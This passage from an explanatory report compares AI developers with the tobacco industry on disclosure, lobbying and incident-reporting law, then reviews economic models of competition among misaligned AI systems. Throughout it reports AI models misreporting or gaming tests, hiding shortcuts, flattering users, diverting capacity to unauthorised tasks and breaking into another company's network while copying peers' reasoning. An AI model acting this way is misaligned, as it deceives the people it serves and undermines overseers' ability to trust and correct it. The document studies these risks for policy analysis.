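None of these cases involves misalignment in the sense of a model pursuing the wrong goal, and no known document shows a developer hiding evidence of such misalignment. But it is too early to conclude much from this. The first study of tobacco companies' internal documents appeared only in 1995, more than forty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting.

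### Asking for more proof

AI companies have sometimes responded to accusations much as tobacco companies did. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard a claim that Instagram, owned by Meta, and YouTube were designed to be addictive. Experts for the two companies argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products, but the jury found against both companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports the experts' argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* and sees it as the tobacco industry's old reply that "more research is needed".

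An expert can ask for better evidence honestly, though, and researchers do disagree about how much harm social media does to young people. Judge Kessler condemned cigarette companies for publicly disputing what their own scientists accepted in private, not merely for disputing the science. Outsiders can rarely check for this mismatch without internal documents, which is one reason manufactured doubt is hard to expose while it is still misleading people.

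### Money and politics

AI companies also spend heavily on politics. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors helped launch Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The political group opposes strict state regulation of AI.

But the AI industry is less united than the cigarette companies were. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation. The Plaza Hotel plan depended on nearly every major company saying the same thing. If one company had admitted that cigarettes cause cancer, smokers who heard it would have found it hard to believe the others. More than half of smokers in the 1960s thought that most people would not be convinced until the industry admitted it.

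Tobacco companies used voluntary promises to avoid binding rules. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a British-based company, which shows that the industry knew its voluntary codes did not work. The companies valued the codes because these helped prevent effective laws and improved the companies' access to governments. AI companies have also made many voluntary commitments, starting with a set agreed with the White House in 2023. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that developers who cooperate voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws, an exchange somewhat like the one that cigarette companies accepted in 1965. The AI commitments are not a sham, since some developers have done the testing they promised, but a company that only wanted to delay regulation would make similar promises.

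### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The two industries differ in that AI executives often advertise, and perhaps exaggerate, the danger of their products. Kayser-Bril thinks this is a new strategy with the same purpose. He argues that warning that AI could wipe out civilisation makes discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms seem small, and makes the companies appear to be the only ones able to control the technology. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new models in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them paused. In his account, official documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 never mentioned the collapse of society. By September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the companies' warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules.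 Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives each noticed how well the story worked than that they met in secret.

The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the warnings are sincere. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more. Some of the loudest warnings have come from people who gave up money to make them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". By contrast, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he is not worried.

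Alexander also shows that some executives held these views before they had anything to sell. In 2013, Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, did not work in technology but was discussing how superintelligent AI might destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. His 2026 call for developers to coordinate and slow down is consistent with what he said then.

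This is a strong reply to the claim that executives made up the danger, but a weaker one to the claim that they benefit from talking about it, because even a sincere warning can draw attention away from other problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this effect in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about AI catastrophes became more worried about them, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Politicians have less time than survey participants, so the warnings might still affect what they choose to work on.

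Warnings of catastrophe do not make misaligned AI look safe. A tobacco company that behaved like Anthropic would have published Teague's review in 1953 and asked its competitors to make fewer cigarettes. Developers have reported break-ins by their own models, flattery that they failed to test for, and training that accidentally taught a model not to disclose its shortcuts. However, a buyer who hears a developer warn of extinction may still worry too little about an assistant that fakes its test results.

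### Doubt that nobody has to manufacture

Experts already disagree about whether misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, so a company that wanted to encourage doubt would not have to invent any. Nielsen suggests that years of training in different fields give people different intuitions. Physicists and chemists tend to believe that nature contains undiscovered ways of doing enormous damage, while economists have less of this intuition and often find the risk unconvincing.

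Nielsen also describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make the disagreement hard to settle. If somebody can describe in detail how a superintelligent system would cause a disaster, then discovering that method did not take superhuman intelligence. If the argument is convincing enough, people will act on it and prevent the disaster, so the prediction will seem wrong. And people who can think of a workable method have good reasons not to publish it. Someone who demands a detailed, proven route to catastrophe, perhaps sincerely, is therefore asking for evidence that, like a randomised trial of smoking, is unlikely to be produced.

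Doctors in the 1950s could count deaths from lung cancer, and AI researchers can similarly measure smaller faults such as sycophancy and reward hacking. Few experts deny that these faults exist, though they disagree about how much they matter. A seller who wanted to create doubt about them would probably have to dispute particular measurements, for example by arguing that a test was unrealistic.

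An AI developer would not need to sustain doubt for long. Cigarette companies had to sustain it for decades because they went on selling much the same product. A developer may replace an AI model within a year, so an honest argument about whether a test was fair could easily continue after the model was replaced. The developer could then say that the evidence was out of date, even if the new model had the same fault.

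### Relying on developers to tell

Much of what the public knows about misalignment in commercial models comes from their developers. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery themselves, however, and Hugging Face detected the attack on its network before OpenAI said whose models were responsible. But if Google had kept its training accident to itself, outsiders would have had little chance of finding out.

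The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, in theory, voluntary disclosure reveals almost everything if buyers assume the worst about sellers who keep quiet. Suppose that developers' rates of hidden shortcuts are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, and that each developer knows its own rate. If buyers assume that a silent developer has the average rate of 10 percent, every developer with a lower rate will publish. The remaining developers then average 15 percent, so those between 10 and 15 percent will publish too. This continues until only the very worst developers have nothing to gain by publishing.

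Silence is less revealing if some developers have never measured the fault. Suppose that half of them have not, and that buyers cannot tell which. Developers who know their rate will now publish only if it is below some threshold t, where t is the rate that buyers expect from a silent developer. If s is the share of informed developers who keep quiet, then

s = (20 − t) / 20

t = (10 + s × (20 + t) / 2) / (1 + s)

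which gives a threshold of about 11.7 percent. Roughly 41 percent of the developers who know their rate will hide it, and they are the ones with the worst rates. A developer who expects bad news can also avoid measuring the fault at all. A law that requires developers both to test and to report takes away this excuse.

### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must report within 24 hours. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

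The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. The duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

These laws would probably have covered few of the faults that matter most to the filtering argument. California's law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, because it injured nobody. Flattery and hidden shortcuts in customers' software almost certainly would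 not have qualified.

Employees can reveal what a company would rather not report. Some of the most damaging tobacco documents came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who secretly copied thousands of pages at a law firm that represented the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported on it.

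European whistleblower protections have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. California's law bars large developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. But it mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found that a coding assistant was hiding its shortcuts from customers might have to rely on ordinary employment law.

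## What do economic models predict about competition among misaligned AI systems?

Economists have recently begun to model what happens when misaligned AI systems compete, and their predictions depend partly on whose goals they use to judge misalignment. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on his social network and then learns that it is increasing political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, the system is misaligned with its operator. If he doesn't mind and leaves it running, it is misaligned only with society.

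Competition gives Mark a reason to fix problems that bother him or his customers. But Korinek and Balwit point out that an operator may not know about harm to other people, and may have too little incentive to find out. Several economists and computer scientists have since modeled competition mathematically, which Korinek and Balwit did not do. Some of them ask whether users get what they want, and others ask whether people in general do.

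### When rival biases cancel

The most hopeful result concerns users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that someone choosing among several misaligned AI systems can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned one. The main condition is that her goals lie close to a weighted mix of the competitors' goals:

u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

Here u is how much the user values an outcome, U₁ to Uₖ are how much the k competing developers value it, the weights w are zero or positive, and c is a constant. The formula has to hold for every choice the user might make and every state of the world.

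One of the paper's examples is a doctor who asks AI systems what to prescribe, when drug companies own or sponsor the systems. Suppose companies A and B each make a drug, and each drug is right for half of all patients. The right drug gives a patient 10 points of benefit, and the wrong one gives 6. The doctor cares only about patients' benefit. The companies care about it too, but each counts an extra 5 points whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. Company A would therefore like every patient to take its drug. Even for a patient who needs B's drug, A counts 6 + 5 = 11 points if the patient takes A's drug and only 10 if the patient takes B's.

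These two biases cancel. Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, one company gains 5 points, so the average of the companies' goals is the patient's benefit plus a constant 2.5. The table shows the average result per patient.

| The doctor follows | Patient | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that always favours A | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Advice that always favours B | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Honest advice | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

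Suppose both systems give biased advice and the doctor has picked A's. Company B then gets 8 points. If B makes its system honest, the doctor will switch to it, which raises B's score to 12.5, and A cannot win her back with biased advice.

The same reasoning works whenever some weighted mix of the developers' goals matches the user's. If she is doing worse than she could, the weighted sum of the developers' scores is also lower than it could be. At least one developer would therefore gain if she got the best possible advice, and that developer can provide it.

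This version of the result applies to a user who evaluates all the systems and then picks one. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who consults every system before each decision, but these also require that a perfectly aligned system could have taught her what she needed to know.

Now suppose that both companies share the profits from one branded drug, and that a cheap generic is the right choice for half of all patients. Each company counts an extra 5 points for every branded prescription. No mix of their goals removes the bias, because both companies favor the branded drug. If both systems always recommend it, patients score 8 and each company scores 13. Honest advice would raise patients' score to 10 but lower each company's to 12.5, so neither company will offer it.

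The companies in these examples care about what the doctor prescribes, but not about winning her as a customer. Adding a subscription fee can make them honest again even when they share a bias. If doctors divide equally between two identical systems, a company that becomes honest doubles its customers. It gains half a fee per patient and loses half a point, so it benefits from honesty if the fee is worth more than 1 point. This is the ordinary filtering argument, and it works here because the doctor can tell which system is better for her patients.

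That ability is a strong assumption. The user in Collina and colleagues' model knows how each system will behave, or at least what average result she would get from it, so she doesn't face the main difficulty with a credence good. The result also concerns only what the user wants. If every developer dislikes fraud, a fraudster's goals will not match any mix of the developers' goals, and this shared "bias" protects the public, but a single developer that doesn't mind fraud could be enough to remove that protection.

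### Do different models make different mistakes?

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition might hold even if every developer is aiming at the same target, because each will miss it in a different direction. Suppose each model's error has a part of size s that all models share and a random part of typical size σ. Averaging k models leaves a typical error of

√(s² + σ²/k)

If the models share no error, averaging 100 of them cuts the typical error to a tenth. If each model's error has a shared part and a random part, both of size 1, one model's typical error is about 1.41, and averaging any number of models cannot bring the typical error below 1.

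Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent a person and 100 rewordings of that prompt to represent AI systems. Some mix of the 100 matched the "person" much better than any one of them did. This is weak evidence about real products, since the rewordings were all variations on the right answer. A better test compared real people's answers to opinion surveys with those of real language models, and again a mix fitted better than any single model. (A mix can never fit worse than the best single model, because it can put all its weight on that model.)

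Other research suggests that real models share many errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, chance alone would produce about 33 percent. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is discouraging because buyers tend to prefer those models.

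Kim and colleagues measured factual errors, which could be similar across models even if the models' goals differed. Sycophancy is closer to a goal, and tests by Cheng and colleagues suggest that leading models share this tendency. A buyer can choose the least sycophantic model, but combining several sycophantic models will not produce frank advice.

Other faults vary more between models. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, so buyers who dislike guessing can choose one that does it less. Commercial biases, such as recommending the developer's own hosting service, should also differ between companies. The condition is therefore most plausible for biases that come from a company's business interests, and least plausible for faults that come from training methods the whole industry uses.

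### How prices can restrain an AI agent

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a model in which buyers do not choose between AI products and firms cannot replace a misaligned agent with a better one. Instead, wages and prices restrain the agent by affecting the value of its work.

Each firm owns a fixed amount of AI capacity, A. Its agent uses part of this for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as making software pass a test without working properly. The firm's owner knows the agent's aims but cannot control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise

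J = m × Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

The first part is the firm's profit, Π, multiplied by m, the share the firm can expect to keep after a possible disaster. The second is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. A higher ψ means the agent cares more about this reward, and b₀ sets how quickly the extra reward fades as the agent diverts more.

If agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work for their engineers to build on. They then want fewer engineers, so wages fall until all the engineers have jobs again. With useful AI work scarce and engineers cheap, a little more useful work would add a lot to profit. The agents care about profit, so they shift some capacity back to useful work. In Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity reduces output by 13 percent but raises the value of the next unit of useful work by 74 percent. An agent that cared only about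 its unauthorised task would still divert all its capacity.

The risk of a disaster weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes that diversion can harm other firms, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face, and that the chance of a loss shared by the whole economy rises with total diversion, X:

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

m = 1 − q + ρq

Here ξ is how sensitive the risk is to diversion, and ρ is the share of income that survives the disaster. A disaster reduces the firm's profits but not the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. An agent that expects other agents to divert a lot will therefore expect its firm to keep less profit, which makes useful work less attractive to it too. This feedback disappears if a disaster would reduce the rewards from useful work and from the unauthorised task in the same proportion.

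Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. Pinter's example has three possible equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of the economy's capacity. The other figures in the table follow from the example's equations.

| Share diverted | Output before any disaster | Chance of disaster | Expected income | Value of a little more useful work, to the firm | The same, to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
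| 0.03 | 0.99 | 14% | 0.86 | 0.205 | 0.176 |
| 0.35 | 0.92 | 83% | 0.16 | 0.284 | 0.051 |
| 0.87 | 0.66 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.024 |

As expected, scarcity makes useful work more valuable to the firm, five times as valuable in the worst equilibrium as in the best. But the agent gives that value much less weight, because the firm will probably lose nearly all its income anyway. The middle equilibrium is unstable. If agents there expect slightly more diversion than 0.35, they will divert even more than that, and the economy can move towards 0.87.

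The example is deliberately extreme. Even in the best equilibrium, there is a 14 percent chance of a disaster that destroys 99 percent of income. If the risk of disaster did not depend on diversion, there would be only one equilibrium.

### Investment and verification

Firms in Pinter's basic model buy too much AI. Each owner knows that its own agent will divert some of any new capacity, but ignores the effect of all firms expanding together. That expansion raises wages, which makes useful work less profitable. Agents then divert more capacity, which makes a disaster more likely. In one example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people.

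With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and people use the two together. If device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws software agents back to useful work. Pinter gives an example in which agents divert 61 percent of capacity in the first industry and 0.25 percent in the second. People gain if the second industry buys slightly more AI, and this held in 25 of 27 variations. A small tax on AI helps people if it applies to the first industry but hurts them if it applies to the second.

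Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for fake work. Verification reduces diversion, but more of it does not always make people better off. If all firms verify more, they produce more and bid up wages, which undoes part of the improvement. Without any risk of disaster, people would gain if every firm verified slightly less than it chose to. People gain more clearly when firms shift a little money from AI capacity to verification, because diversion and risk fall while useful output barely changes at first. But firms have to make the shift together, because one firm's diversion hardly affects the overall risk.

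Many firms rent AI from the same few developers, so Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms. This controller would have reason to divert more, because diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, but also reason to divert less, because a disaster would harm all of them. Either reason can be stronger, so the model does not show whether a concentrated AI industry would be safer.

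To get a sense of realistic numbers, Pinter collected 12 AI responses about a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms. Three each came from models labelled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, whose exact versions he could not verify. The responses' central estimates imply that agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 percent of capacity, that the yearly chance of a disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent, and that there is only one equilibrium.

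These figures are a weak basis for optimism. The low diversion comes mostly from the AI models' guesses about how much agents would divert if there were no risk of disaster. Adding the risk raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. The guesses may also be wrong about how often AI models misbehave, or biased in AI's favour. Some of the models' pessimistic scenarios were much worse, and two implied disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests measuring how much capacity real agents divert.

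### When selection acts on the AI's own goals

An agent's goals never change in Pinter's basic model, but they do in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), which models an economy where machines make both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts making consumer goods. Making one copy is best for people, because the copy replaces the old machine and everything else is left for them to consume.

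A small copying error might create a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself on average, while the others only replace themselves. If nobody can tell it from the others, the number of its descendants will grow by 1 percent each generation. They would number a million after about 1,400 generations if nothing stopped them.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop the spread of machines that copy themselves too much. Those machines can become worthless, and firms, which still control the electricity, then have no reason to power them to make more. But if buyers can judge machines only by an imperfect signal of what they produce, Ely and Szentes find that the good outcome is always unstable, however accurate the signal. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

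Such a tiny imperfection matters because the smallest errors are the hardest to see. As a rough illustration, suppose a machine that makes a share δ of extra copies gains a growth advantage of δ, and the market reduces its growth by 100 × δ². At δ = 0.1 the penalty is ten times the advantage and the machine dies out, but at δ = 0.001 the advantage is ten times the penalty and the machine spreads. Better monitoring increases the 100, but for small enough errors the advantage will still exceed the penalty.

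The result depends on machines reproducing without people choosing or correcting their software. AI developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, but they also choose which models to build on, and they could go back to an old copy if they noticed drift. The economic model provides little information about how soon people would have to notice it.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether AI agents could police each other once they do all the productive work. He tests this with 100 simulated farms, each run by an AI agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Half of the farms grow hops and half grow barley, and they must trade to make beer. Each agent decides how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in expansion. In every round 40 farms close, and the farms that invest most are the most likely to take over the closed farms' places and pass on their own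 written principles. The agents revise these principles after each round.

All the agents start with a principle of giving at least half of their beer to people. A farm that gives away half has only half as much to invest as one that keeps everything, so selection favors farms that give away less. Chassang compared four sets of starting principles, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each set.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Successful trades |
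|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and refuse to trade with farms that don't | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| The same, and refuse farms that trade with just anyone | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| The same, but relax the rules when sharing becomes rare | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the decline but did not stop it. Under the first three sets of principles, farms were giving away only about 6 percent of their beer by the last 20 rounds. The third set also prevented so many trades that people got hardly any more beer than under the second.

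Strict principles fail once selfish farms gain a foothold. Suppose strict farms give away half of their beer and trade only with each other, which leaves selfish farms to trade among themselves. If selfish farms make up a share u of the population, they will grow faster when

u > 0.5 × (1 − u)

which is true as soon as they exceed a third. The most successful principles let farms share less and trade more freely when generous partners become scarce, so that they survive to share later. They still lost ground over time.

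Chassang says his main strong assumption is that agents can read each other's principles before trading. A deceptive agent could publish generous principles and then ignore them. He adds that agents can police each other only if many independent agents need to trade, so the method would not work if a few integrated companies produced everything.

He sees an early sign of this kind of selection in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents set up a shared message board, and ideas spread among them even though they did not fully copy themselves. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another called it "clearly unethical" and refused.

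### Speed against safety

Competition can also affect how much safety work developers do before anyone buys their product. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

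Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. To see how this can happen, suppose the winner of a race between two developers earns 100 if all goes well. But there is a 20 percent chance that the technology causes a catastrophe, which costs each developer 600 whoever built it. A developer with no rival would expect

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40

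and would not build it. If a rival is certain to go ahead, however, staying out has an expected value of −120. Racing with an even chance of winning has an expected value of

0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −80

which is better than −120. Both developers would prefer that neither raced, but each has to trust the other to stop.

UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests this could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that slows every company lets each one be careful without falling behind. The economists also find that giving firms more resources can reduce risk when there are few firms but increases it when there are many. A public project that put safety first could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

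The commercial pressure is large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI growth over five years. Mills also cites people, including President Trump, who expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to keep companies careful. This evidence does not show how much safety work any company has given up.

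Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also assume that safety always slows a firm down. This assumption is too pessimistic for alignment windfalls, which are safety improvements that also make a product easier to sell. It is more accurate for safety work that customers cannot see, such as searching for rare or hidden faults.

### Why the models disagree

| | Who or what competes | What the others can observe | Prediction |
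|---|---|---|---|
| Collina and colleagues | Developers, for a user | The results that each system would give her | Good for the user if the developers' biases cancel |
| Pinter | Firms, for workers and customers | Owners know their agents' aims but cannot control them | Prices limit diversion, but less well if it can cause disasters |
| Ely and Szentes | Machines that copy themselves | Each machine's software, perfectly or imperfectly | Good only if people can read the software perfectly |
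| Chassang | AI agents that expand and trade | Each other's written principles | Sharing declines, though flexible enforcement slows this |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Developers, to be first | Not part of the argument | More competitors mean more risk |

The models differ most on the effects of small imperfections. In Collina and colleagues' model, a user whose goals nearly match a mix of the developers' goals does nearly as well as she could. In Ely and Szentes' model, a market in which the machines' software is almost readable ends in ruin. The results differ because a slightly biased answer harms the user a little, once, while a machine that copies itself slightly too much passes that tendency on to its descendants, so the effect compounds.

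Which economic model fits real AI better therefore depends on whether a fault helps an AI system shape its successors. A small bias can stay small while people decide which AI systems to build on. As AI systems do more of the designing, training and testing of new ones, people will have to check that work well enough to stop small faults from accumulating.

The models also seem to disagree about whether more competitors are better. Having more developers makes it more likely that some mix of their goals will match the user's, but it also makes a race more dangerous. Both predictions can be true, because the first is about developers competing to serve a user and the second is about how much safety work they do before they have anything to sell. A user might then be able to choose among many systems with different biases, all released before their developers had done enough safety work.

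The filtering argument relies on buyers gradually discovering a hidden fault and leaving, but no buyer in any of these models does this. Pinter suggests that future models could let firms switch between AI providers and could examine what happens when the providers share the same weaknesses.
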